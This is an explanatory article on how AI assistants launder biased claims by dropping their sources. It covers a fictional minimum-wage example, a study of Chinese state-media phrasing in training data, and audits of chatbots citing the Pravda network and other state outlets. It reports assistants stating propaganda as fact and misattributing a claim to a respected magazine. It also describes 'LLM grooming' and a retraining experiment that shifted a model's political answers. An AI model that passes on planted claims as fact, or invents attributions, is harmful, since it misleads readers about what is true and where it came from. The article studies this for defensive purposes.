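# Source amnesia and the laundering of biased claims through AI assistants

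## What source amnesia and laundering mean

Source amnesia is remembering a claim without remembering where it came from. Psychologists distinguish item memory, the sense of having met a claim before, from source memory, which is knowing where or from whom it came. A person can lose the second and keep the first. Laundering, a term borrowed from finance, means passing a claim through an intermediary so that it reaches people without its original source. Both ideas apply to AI assistants (chatbots and AI search tools that answer questions in their own words), because they pass on claims from a very large number of sources to one reader in the same voice.

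The worry is mostly about biased claims, which someone has selected or framed to favour one side. They come from partisan sources, meaning outlets, parties, governments or interest groups with a stake in the matter. An outlet that a government controls is usually called a state source. A biased claim may be false, unsettled or true.

### A claim about a minimum-wage law

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage in September. The following spring the *Shift Ledger*, an opinion site funded by a restaurant owners' association, reports that the law has eliminated 4,000 restaurant jobs. The number comes from official statistics, and restaurant employment did fall by that much in the six months after the law took effect. The article leaves out that restaurants in this state shed several thousand jobs every winter.

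Ruth, who has no strong view on wages, asks an assistant what the law has done. The answer tells her that pay has risen for the lowest earners, that critics point to 4,000 lost restaurant jobs, and that economists disagree about the longer run. It reads as balanced. A month later, over lunch, she tells a colleague she read that the law cost 4,000 jobs. (Site, law and reader are all fictional.)

The claim has gone through five steps, and its origin can drop out at any of them.

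1. Publication. The *Shift Ledger* may not disclose who pays for it, or may do so on a page that few visitors open.
2. Training or retrieval. A company trains a model on text that includes the article, or a search tool fetches the article when Ruth asks her question. By then other sites may have copied the figure without the name, and the assistant may draw on one of those.
3. The written answer. The assistant puts the figure in a sentence of its own. The word "critics" is all that remains of the restaurant owners. It tells Ruth that the claim has a side, though not whose.
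4. Memory. Ruth may have seen a link to the *Shift Ledger* and even known what it was. Over a month she can lose that and keep the number.
5. Repetition. Her colleague hears the figure from Ruth, whom he trusts, and "I read" gives him nowhere to look. If she posts it online, a search tool or a training run can pick it up again, now as Ruth's.

An origin that drops out early stays out unless somebody goes and looks for it. Ruth can't forget a name that she never saw.

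How a published claim reaches an answer depends on where the assistant gets its material. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and each prediction slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights. What it learns is spread across those weights. It keeps no separate record linking the 4,000 jobs to the *Shift Ledger*, although it may have learned the connection if the two often appeared together. When the model answers from training alone, it relies on the weights. With retrieval, the assistant first runs a search and gives the model text from some of the results along with the question. The assistant still has each page's address, so it can attach a citation (a link or reference beside the statement), though it doesn't have to. Training still affects the answer, because it influences which parts of a page the model selects and what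 it treats as a fair summary.

### The word before chatbots

A real counterpart to the *Shift Ledger* is Tech Central Station, an opinion site that the journalist Nicholas Confessore described in Washington Monthly's *Meet the Press* (2003). The columnist James Glassman hosted the site, and the DCI Group, a Washington lobbying firm, published it. AT&T, ExxonMobil and Microsoft were early sponsors. Until 2000, Glassman had written about the government's case against Microsoft only once. After Microsoft became a sponsor, he attacked the case in nearly two dozen columns for the site and in op-eds for a dozen or so other publications. Confessore called this practice "idea laundering". He reasoned that an argument gains weight when a journalist makes it instead of a lobbyist, because people trust a seemingly independent observer more than a paid agent.

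Not everyone agreed that a claim's source matters. A passage in Crooked Timber's *Flack Central Station* (2003) called the habit of discounting lobbyists irrational, a version of the ad hominem fallacy, because an argument should be judged on its premises and logic. That seems right when a reader can check the whole argument. It is less convincing for the 4,000 jobs, where the number is correct and the inference looks natural, but the argument leaves out a fact about winters. Knowing who chose the numbers is the best reason a reader has to look for that fact.

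The more common phrase, "information laundering", goes back to a 2012 theory by Adam Klein, a communication scholar who studied white supremacist groups online. According to *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies* (Korta, 2018), Klein shifted his focus from what hate sites publish to how the rest of the web connects to them. In his theory, racist rhetoric passes through search engines, news sites, blogs and social networks until it appears in ordinary political talk looking like legitimate information. The movement behind it gains standing from what Klein called "a borrowed network of associations". His examples included Holocaust denial and the rumour that Barack Obama was not born in the United States.

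Later writers extended the theory to conspiracy theories and state propaganda, and took the comparison with money laundering more literally. Korta's version and the German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering*, from the same year, both use the three phases that financial investigators use. In placement, someone puts the material into circulation, often from an account that hides its owner. In layering, the material passes through intermediaries, each a little more respectable than the last. In integration, trusted outlets or large numbers of ordinary users take it up. One of the German Marshall Fund's examples is "Jenna Abrams", a Twitter persona that the company linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The account had posted since 2014, often about non-political subjects, and established publications quoted it.

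Information laundering does not require the internet, and Arjomand's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* criticises Klein for tying the concept to it. Arjomand gives an example from 1972, when a Kuwaiti daily, *Al Siyassa*, reported that the CIA had been complicit in plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi. Three leading Indian newspapers reproduced the story, and communist members of parliament demanded an official investigation. The KGB had planted the story. Because *Al Siyassa* was known for independence and moderation, an accusation that it was carrying Soviet propaganda would have sounded implausible.

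The same pattern works faster now. Centre for Information Resilience's *How the Kremlin launders disinformation around the globe* describes an outlet called Yala News, which published many social media posts identical to ones Russian state media had carried a few hours earlier. By 2025 there were enough cases for Harrell, Master and colleagues (2025) to build a taxonomy of the actors, tactics and techniques involved. Each of these operations needed several intermediaries, but the claim Ruth reads passes through only one, the AI assistant, in the few seconds before she sees the answer.

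### Neither intent nor falsehood is necessary

Much of this work concerns deliberate campaigns, and some of it defines laundering as intentional. Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in Germany*, calls laundering a stratagem hostile actors use to legitimise false or deceitful information. But the study's categories include an "accidental actor", an outlet that occasionally passes on pro-Kremlin content for unknown reasons, and allow for the first distortion of a story to be accidental. Klein (2017), in *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, likewise writes that search engines, blogs and social networks can do the laundering "unwittingly". Even at Tech Central Station, Confessore supposed that most contributors were only voicing opinions they already held.

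Assistants belong at this unwitting end. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in *Nature* that uses the word "laundering" for what models do with state media, but treats the effect as a by-product of training. The sense of laundering that fits Ruth's case therefore doesn't require anyone to intend it. The restaurant owners would be pleased with the outcome, but they needn't have planned it, and the company that built the assistant may never have heard of them.

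A laundered claim doesn't have to be false either. Carrasco Rodríguez lists "misappropriation", the use of real facts or connections to mislead, among the techniques, and the study found pro-Kremlin outlets working from accurate reports in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Its definition does require some distortion, so sharing a story unaltered doesn't count as laundering. That condition is too strict for assistants, because an assistant can repeat the figure of 4,000 jobs to Ruth exactly and leave out only who went looking for them.

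This definition may be too broad. An assistant that gives the boiling point of water without naming a textbook has also dropped a source, and nobody should mind. Arjomand offers a useful measure, which treats information as "dirty" to the degree that people would interpret it differently if they could see where it came from. The boiling point is clean by that test. How dirty the jobs figure is depends on how differently Ruth would have interpreted it if she had known who paid for the article, and we can only find that out by asking people like her.

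### Never shown, not noticed, forgotten

If Ruth can't say where the figure came from, it may be because the assistant never told her. Glassman likewise didn't tell his newspaper readers that ExxonMobil sponsored his site when he attacked the Kyoto climate agreement in *The Wall Street Journal* and elsewhere.

A reader may also be shown the origin of a claim and not take it in. Tech Central Station thanked its sponsors prominently, on a page one click from the front page. Native advertising is paid material that sits among a news site's own articles, and Arjomand questions whether a small-print notice of sponsorship tells readers whose work they are looking at. In an assistant's answer, the equivalent would be a small link at the end of a sentence.

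Alternatively, Ruth did notice the name, thought "restaurant lobby", and gave the number less weight. Four weeks later, she remembered the number but not the thought. Only this case is source amnesia in the strict sense.

Readers who were never told a claim's source, who overlooked it, or who forgot it all sound the same when they repeat the claim. If an experiment finds that people don't know where they learned something a month earlier, it hasn't shown that they forgot unless it also checked what they noticed at the time. Disclosing the source helps a reader who was never told, and more prominent disclosure may help one who overlooked it. A reader who forgets has already seen the disclosure and had a chance to discount the claim, so what matters for her is whether she still discounts it after forgetting why.

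A source's name may not tell readers where a claim comes from. Tech Central Station's pages used to give the publisher as "Tech Central Station, L.L.C.", which was accurate but didn't tell readers who was behind the site. After Confessore asked for comment, the wording changed to name the DCI Group. If Ruth had never heard of the *Shift Ledger*, a link to it would tell her just as little about the claim's origin.

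She can also forget either of two sources, the assistant that wrote the sentence or the outlet behind it. She might remember asking a chatbot but not know what it drew on, in which case she will trust the claim as much as she trusts chatbots. She might instead remember the *Shift Ledger* and come to believe that she read the article itself, and then it won't occur to her that the assistant could have changed something. If she remembers only "I read that", she has forgotten both. A finding that people remember or forget "the source" of something they learned from an assistant means little unless it is clear which source the researchers asked about.

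### How many people get news this way

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a survey in dozens of countries, found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. It is higher among people who are extremely interested in news and among those on the far left and far right, so the early users are mostly people who already get plenty of news elsewhere. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

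How people use chatbots for news matters for laundering. The most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%), and about a third use chatbots to summarise news. Some 35% say they use chatbots because they compile stories from different outlets, so the blending of sources is part of the attraction for them. A third also ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, which at least shows an interest in where news comes from.

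National figures vary a good deal with the question asked. Press Gazette gives the Reuters Institute's weekly figure for the United States as 6%. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), put news use at 13% of adults, according to The Next Web (2026). Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that 4% get news from chatbots often, 15% sometimes and 61% never. The British figures are further apart, at 4% from the Reuters Institute and a fifth of adults in Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). Much of that gap probably reflects the difference between weekly use and any use, and between chatbots and AI tools more broadly.

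Still, the 10% probably understates how many people meet claims in this way. It covers only standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Google withholds those summaries for some breaking news but shows them for background questions, such as what a wage law did to jobs. Also, not everyone who asks about a political subject thinks of it as getting news. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of respondents in the nine countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) had used generative AI to get information of some kind in the past week. The figure was 24% a year earlier.

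## How training separates claims from their sources

Training is the hardest to observe of the five steps between the *Shift Ledger* and Ruth's lunch, because the companies behind the big assistants seldom disclose their training text. Outsiders have to reason from how prediction works, search open collections of web text that probably resemble the undisclosed ones, and test the finished models.

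### Why prediction drops the publisher

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts a model's weights only to improve its prediction of the next words, so a publisher's name matters only where it makes those words easier to predict. In "the law has eliminated 4,000 restaurant jobs", the earlier words help most in predicting the later ones. If ten sites publish the sentence under ten different names, none of the names helps much.

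Probability theory makes the point more exactly. Suppose each passage has a source, s, that the model can't see. The best possible predictor then works with an average over all sources:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(s | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, s)

The first factor is how likely it is that source s wrote the text so far, and the second is how s would continue it. Training depends only on the total, so a model can predict very well without learning which source contributed what. Anything in a question that makes some sources more likely, such as the language it is written in, also shifts the average towards the way those sources write. Real models only approximate this, and later training in how to answer questions changes them further.

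Often the publisher's name appears only in the web address or in a line at the top or bottom of the page, and people who prepare training text tend to remove such lines. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report that when they prepared text for a model of 34 European languages, they deleted repeated lines, including references to other articles and the standard text at the beginning and end of documents. A notice that the *Shift Ledger* belongs to a restaurant owners' association would be the same on every page of the site, which makes it a likely candidate for deletion.

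### State phrasing on other people's websites

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the *Nature* study that calls the effect laundering. The researchers looked for a source whose wording they could recognise even when it wasn't named. They chose the Chinese state because it sends scripts to party and commercial newspapers, which print them as their own articles. They had 530,694 such articles from an earlier project and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They called the combined set "state-coordinated media".

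The team then compared these articles with the almost 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to look copied. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One saw copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Most of the web isn't about politics, which keeps the overall share low. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ran from 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. In the paper's count, the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own address by 41 to 1. Counting Wikipedia's text wherever it appears is a fairer comparison and lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

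Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since no list of such sites is complete. The ten sites with the most matches include those of the State Council, a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading novels. Most of these pages share stretches of official wording with the state articles rather than reprinting them in full. The researchers think standard official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet by itself, and that this is a more common route into training data than the scripts' own pages.

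This is the second way a source gets lost. Even if training kept a perfect record of web addresses, the address beside a passage about the Party congress might be a machine manufacturer's. In practice, two of the older collections inside CulturaX have missing or faulty addresses. Its makers also removed duplicates, which may have left a copy in the dataset and deleted the original.

### From phrases to answers

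Nobody outside the companies can check whether ChatGPT or Claude was trained on Chinese state-coordinated articles. But models can sometimes complete passages that appeared often in their training data, and Waight and colleagues used this as a test. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text and gave five commercial models the first half of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation came close to the real one. Memorisation rates ran from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web. In a large sample of web text, the first halves of the state phrases had more varied endings than those of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases weren't simply easier to guess.

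One of the ordinary phrases that a model completed word for word is a notice telling other websites to keep the source's name when they reuse an article.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, repeats the test on ten newer models and reports higher rates in newer and larger ones. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the newer models received an added instruction to continue the text without comment and could give answers four times as long.

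A model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily express the slogan's views when it answers questions. To test whether it would, the team took Llama 2 13b, a small open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three versions. One was trained on scripted articles from the state-controlled press, another on unscripted articles from the same press, roughly matched for topic and year, and the third on general Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. All three then had the same brief training in answering questions, mostly in English. The team used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a base model that had received only the brief training.

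The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. (This measures how often the answers shifted, not how far.) The other two versions moved in the same direction, but less. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles stated as fact that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

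This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text and observes the result, so most of the causal argument depends on it. An anonymous reviewer for *Nature* objected that companies don't train models almost entirely on propaganda. In commercial training, such text is a small part of a mixture that also includes neutral and opposing material. The authors agreed that the experiment is only suggestive and noted a further problem, that models are more strongly influenced by the text they are trained on last. That can't explain the difference between the three versions, however, because each was trained on its extra text at the same stage. The team also got similar results with a later model, Llama 3.1 8B.

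### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so the team varied the language of the questions instead. If a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when asked a question in Chinese, its answer should be more favourable to China's government than when asked the same question in English. In late 2023 the team put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each came from. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

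The team then used AI models as judges, which let it test more systems. The Chinese answer won in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It won in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

Because researchers' questions may not resemble those of ordinary users, the team repeated the comparison with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap remained. The team also read a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics and found that nearly half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, often a school essay or a work document, rather than answer a question. Users who submit this text as their own may be putting their names on wording that came from a government ministry.

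To test whether China is a special case, the team studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. National media are likely to supply much of the training text about such a country's politics in its main language. The team asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favorable to those in power than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages gave the more favorable answer about equally often, or English did so more often.

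### Other explanations

The correlation across 37 countries mostly reflects favour towards a country's own government, rather than a general tendency to write more warmly in some languages than in others. When the same 37 languages were used to ask about the United States and China, the link with press freedom largely disappeared. The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom and, in nearly all cases, when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

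Patriotism is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model that learned from them would show the same gap even without government involvement. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages did make the model more favorable to China's government. But public patriotism doesn't explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on broadly similar topics.

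"Ordinary" Chinese web text is also what remains after censorship. This complicates any account of bias based on lost sources, because deleting criticism can make an assistant's answer more favourable without the assistant repeating anyone's claim, which leaves no source to restore.

Waight and colleagues don't think any single study settles the matter, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results together better than the alternatives do. That seems right for China, where there is evidence for each link between the script and the changed answer. For the 37 other countries, the argument relies mostly on their resemblance to China. The six studies measured whether answers lean towards a government, but none involved asking a model where a claim came from. How pretraining works and where the copies appear strongly suggest that the source gets lost, but this is an inference.

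The paper's main findings reappear in newer models. It spent almost a year and a half in review, and the authors admit in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies had essentially retired the models it tested by the time it appeared, so they reran the main tests on models that were current in the spring of 2026. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still give more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* again finds that less press freedom goes with more favourable answers in the national language.

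The reruns cover only questions that a model answered in both languages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this excludes almost a quarter of the questions in the Chinese-English test, though the exclusion is reasonable because a refusal usually loses the comparison. The companion site doesn't include a repeat of the retraining experiment on a model of the same generation as those in the reruns, so the evidence about causes is older than the evidence about the pattern.

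A small gap between a model's answers in different languages can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within a single language and finds DeepSeek's the most pro-China in both English and Chinese. Its training text may not be the reason, since the Chinese government also regulates the company. Developers elsewhere could remove the gap by quietly translating every question into English. *Cross-Model Audit* warns that this would remove a visible symptom but leave the influence in place.

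### Companies, parties and interest groups

Waight and colleagues expect similar effects from any institution large enough to spread its own wording widely across the web, such as a company, interest group or religious denomination. They predict the strongest influence for institutions that produce a lot of text and phrase their main ideas consistently. Their influence would also be greater in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

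Their evidence beyond state media is a small study of childhood vaccination. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on the age at which to give a particular dose, then asked three models, in each country's main language, for the right age. The most common answer was the American one, whatever the language. Among the 487 recommendations that differ from America's, they estimate that GPT-4o gives a country's own age about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers live there, and almost 17% when 98% do.

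That supports the part of the prediction about language, but it is weak evidence for the rest. A health ministry is still a state body, and a vaccination schedule isn't an argument for one side. The dominance of the American schedule may be more informative. A parent in Zagreb who asks in Croatian could get an American recommendation with no sign that it is American.

An American lobby meets only some of the conditions. Training data contains plenty of English text, and no single group controls it, so the other side's text is usually there too. One article in the *Shift Ledger* would probably not change a model's answers about minimum wages. The restaurant owners would do better if dozens of op-eds and press releases repeated the 4,000-jobs claim in the same words. They would also have an advantage that the paper describes for state media, which often put their articles online for free while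 newspapers such as *The New York Times* go to court to keep theirs out of training. A lobby has the same reason to avoid a paywall. The extension to lobbies is therefore plausible, but testing it would require an archive of a lobby's talking points like the archive of Chinese scripts.

### Leaving text out, or labelling it

The most direct remedy is to remove partisan material before training. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde did this for their model, TildeOpen. They first removed material from a list of web domains, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for AI training than for human readers. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian documents, so they sorted those documents into 200 clusters by topic and discarded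 the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of their Russian documents.

The Chinese figures suggest why the lists weren't enough. If only 12% of the pages with state phrasing are on known government or news sites, a list of those sites misses the other 88%. Removing whole topics catches copies on any site, but it also removes opposing accounts, such as an exiled Russian newspaper's report on the war. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may lose social and cultural nuance, but argue that the available Russian text is one-sided anyway because Russian law has already suppressed most dissent on these subjects. They didn't measure whether the filtering changed the model's answers, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

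The Llama experiment included a later, brief stage of training in answering questions, mostly in English. When Waight and colleagues translated this training into Chinese, the extra favourability towards China's government shrank but didn't vanish. Developers may therefore be able to reduce a lean without finding the text that caused it, but doing so wouldn't tell users where a claim came from.

A developer could also keep the text and label it, putting the publisher's name or web address at the head of every document. The source, s in the formula above, would then be part of the text so far and no longer hidden. The model could learn how each source writes instead of only an average, and it would have a better chance of learning which claims go with which names. Researchers could test this with the design of the Llama experiment, training one version of the model on the scripted articles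 with labels and another on the same articles without them. They could then ask both versions about China and about where their answers came from.

Labels would have the same problem as lists of domains, because a web address identifies the site that carried a page, not who first wrote the words. The label on a script in a commercial newspaper would name the newspaper. Labels on most of the matching pages in CulturaX would name sites with no obvious connection to the state. The label on the *Shift Ledger*'s article would correctly name the *Shift Ledger* but leave out the restaurant owners.

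## How often assistants repeat and cite partisan or state sources

An assistant's answers are easier to study than its training text because anyone can ask a question and read the reply. Since early 2025, at least ten groups have tested assistants with questions about state propaganda. Their headline rates range from 5% to 71%, even though many of them tested the same few assistants. Most of this variation comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted.

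### What an answer can do with a claim

By December 2025, pro-China websites were falsely reporting that eight million people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested assistants on the claim in two audits published in the summer of 2026.

Lin and Blachez report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026) that Mistral's assistant, when asked in Mandarin about a supposed petition, confirmed the claim "according to multiple media reports" and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. When asked the same question in English, it replied that there was no credible evidence of a petition. In NPR's audit, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT instead traced the numbers in the claim to Chinese state media and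 affiliated accounts.

An assistant can repeat a claim as fact, attribute it, cite its source while rebutting it, or cite the source without comment among other links. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which monitors extremism and disinformation, found an example of the last kind when it asked ChatGPT for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Alongside verified sources, the answer included an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*).

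Only some of this is laundering, which happens when an assistant repeats a claim as fact in its own voice. Naming the interested party isn't laundering, even if the reader ends up believing the claim, and neither is linking to a propaganda site to rebut it. A link without comment falls in between, because it reveals the origin only to readers who recognise the site's name. Many people know what RT is, but few will know AmigoNews.net, which Microsoft's Copilot cited for the petition story. VIGINUM, the French government's watchdog for foreign interference, found that employees of Chinese state media run that site and 12 other fake news sites.

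Assistants can also attribute a claim to the wrong source. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. The assistant attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. This did more harm than giving no source would have, because *Le Point* is respectable. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the video.

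### The Pravda network

Many of the audits concerning Russia look for traces of the Pravda network, the group of sites that the makers of TildeOpen blocked from their training text. VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The sites only repost Russian state media and Telegram channels, which gets around the sanctions on outlets such as RT. When an assistant cites a Pravda site, the original publisher is therefore already hidden.

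According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network's apparent strategy is usually called "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that models train on it or search tools fetch it. The network's claims can also reach models indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers rely on heavily for training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors were citing Pravda sites.

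In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, that ten leading assistants had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Seven of the ten linked directly to Pravda articles, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*. The companies have since replaced those models, so the figure applies only to the older versions.

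Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged NewsGuard's study from the same year. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, had used prompts meant to bypass safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They suggested another explanation, data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever anyone else has written about them. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should turn up for all kinds of questions. In their own test, the links came almost entirely from narrow questions that matched Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia.

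Other evidence supports this. ISD found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that assistants are less accurate where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose. Their test is also limited, because links can reveal propaganda that reached an answer through search but not propaganda that came from training.

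### High and low estimates side by side

Later audits looked beyond Pravda. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counts citations of what FDD calls state-aligned media. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four assistants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's figures on state media. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) searched for data voids for its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

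The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, December 2026), found one of the lowest rates. It used a system that writes questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, asks five models those questions and scores the answers.

| Audit | Questions | Tested | What counts | Rate |
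|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDI, 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 2 models | Repeats a contested or false claim from a Kremlin-aligned site | 70% and 71% |
| FDD, 2026 | About 180, on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | 3 assistants | Cites "state-aligned" media | 57% |
| Forum AI, in News Times, 2026 | Foreign policy | 4 assistants | Cites state-controlled media | 35% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 assistants | Repeats the claim | 33% |
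| NPR, 2026 | 30, on 15 false claims from China, Iran and Russia | 6 assistants | Fails to rebut the claim fully | About 25% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 15 on the war in Ukraine, in 5 languages | 4 assistants | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000, on Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | 5 models | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
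| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13, on Pravda claims | 4 assistants | Supports the false claim | 5% |

Three of these rates count citations regardless of how the answer used the source. FDD's rate also depends on which outlets count as state-aligned. Its experts judged every outlet by hand. They included Al Jazeera because the Qatari government provides most of its funding, but left out the BBC, which has state funding but editorial freedom. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so treating it as an ordinary news organisation would give a much lower rate for the same answers. FDD also ended every prompt with "Cite your sources", which invites more links than a normal question would.

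FDD found that Pravda sites or TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared among the citations for 20% of its neutral questions about the war in Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda. Assistants were still citing banned outlets in the second half of 2026. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported on this in July, and in September Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered a similar finding by Reporters Without Borders.

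### One set of answers, several rates

The audit by Alyukov and colleagues shows how much the results depend on what is counted, and they published enough detail for anyone to redo the count. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. In 21 answers the assistant supported a false claim. In 34 it linked to a Pravda site, and four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim.

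A headline could therefore correctly put the rate at 8% (answers that linked to Pravda), 5% (answers that supported the claim), 1% (answers that did both) or 12% (the 51 answers that did at least one).

None of these figures is quite the rate of laundering. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, about two-thirds warned that it was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The other third, about ten, listed the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports", which treats it as a news outlet. Adding those ten to the 21 gives about 7%, probably the fairest estimate for this set. Seventeen of the 21 supported a false claim without linking to Pravda, so an audit that counted only Pravda links would miss them.

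Counting refusals as failures can change a rate even more. In NewsGuard's audit for June 2025, 94 of 330 answers contained false information (28%) and another 38 gave no real answer. NewsGuard counts both as failures, so its headline rate was 40%. The same rule explains most of the result in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), where Chinese assistants failed 53% of the time and Western ones 24%. The Chinese assistants often declined to discuss subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. Those refusals may suit the Chinese government, but they don't pass on anyone's claims. The Estonian Language Institute's benchmark uses nearly the opposite standard. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), it rates models on avoiding positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, so a refusal would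 presumably pass.

### Why the questions matter so much

ISD measured the effect of wording by asking about each topic in three ways. On Ukrainian refugees, for example, the neutral question was how European states support them, while in the most loaded version the user posed as a journalist looking for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for the most loaded. The overall figure of 18% is the average of three groups of equal size. If 90% of the questions had been neutral and the rest split evenly between the other two types, it would have been 12%. Only the companies know what mix of questions real users ask.

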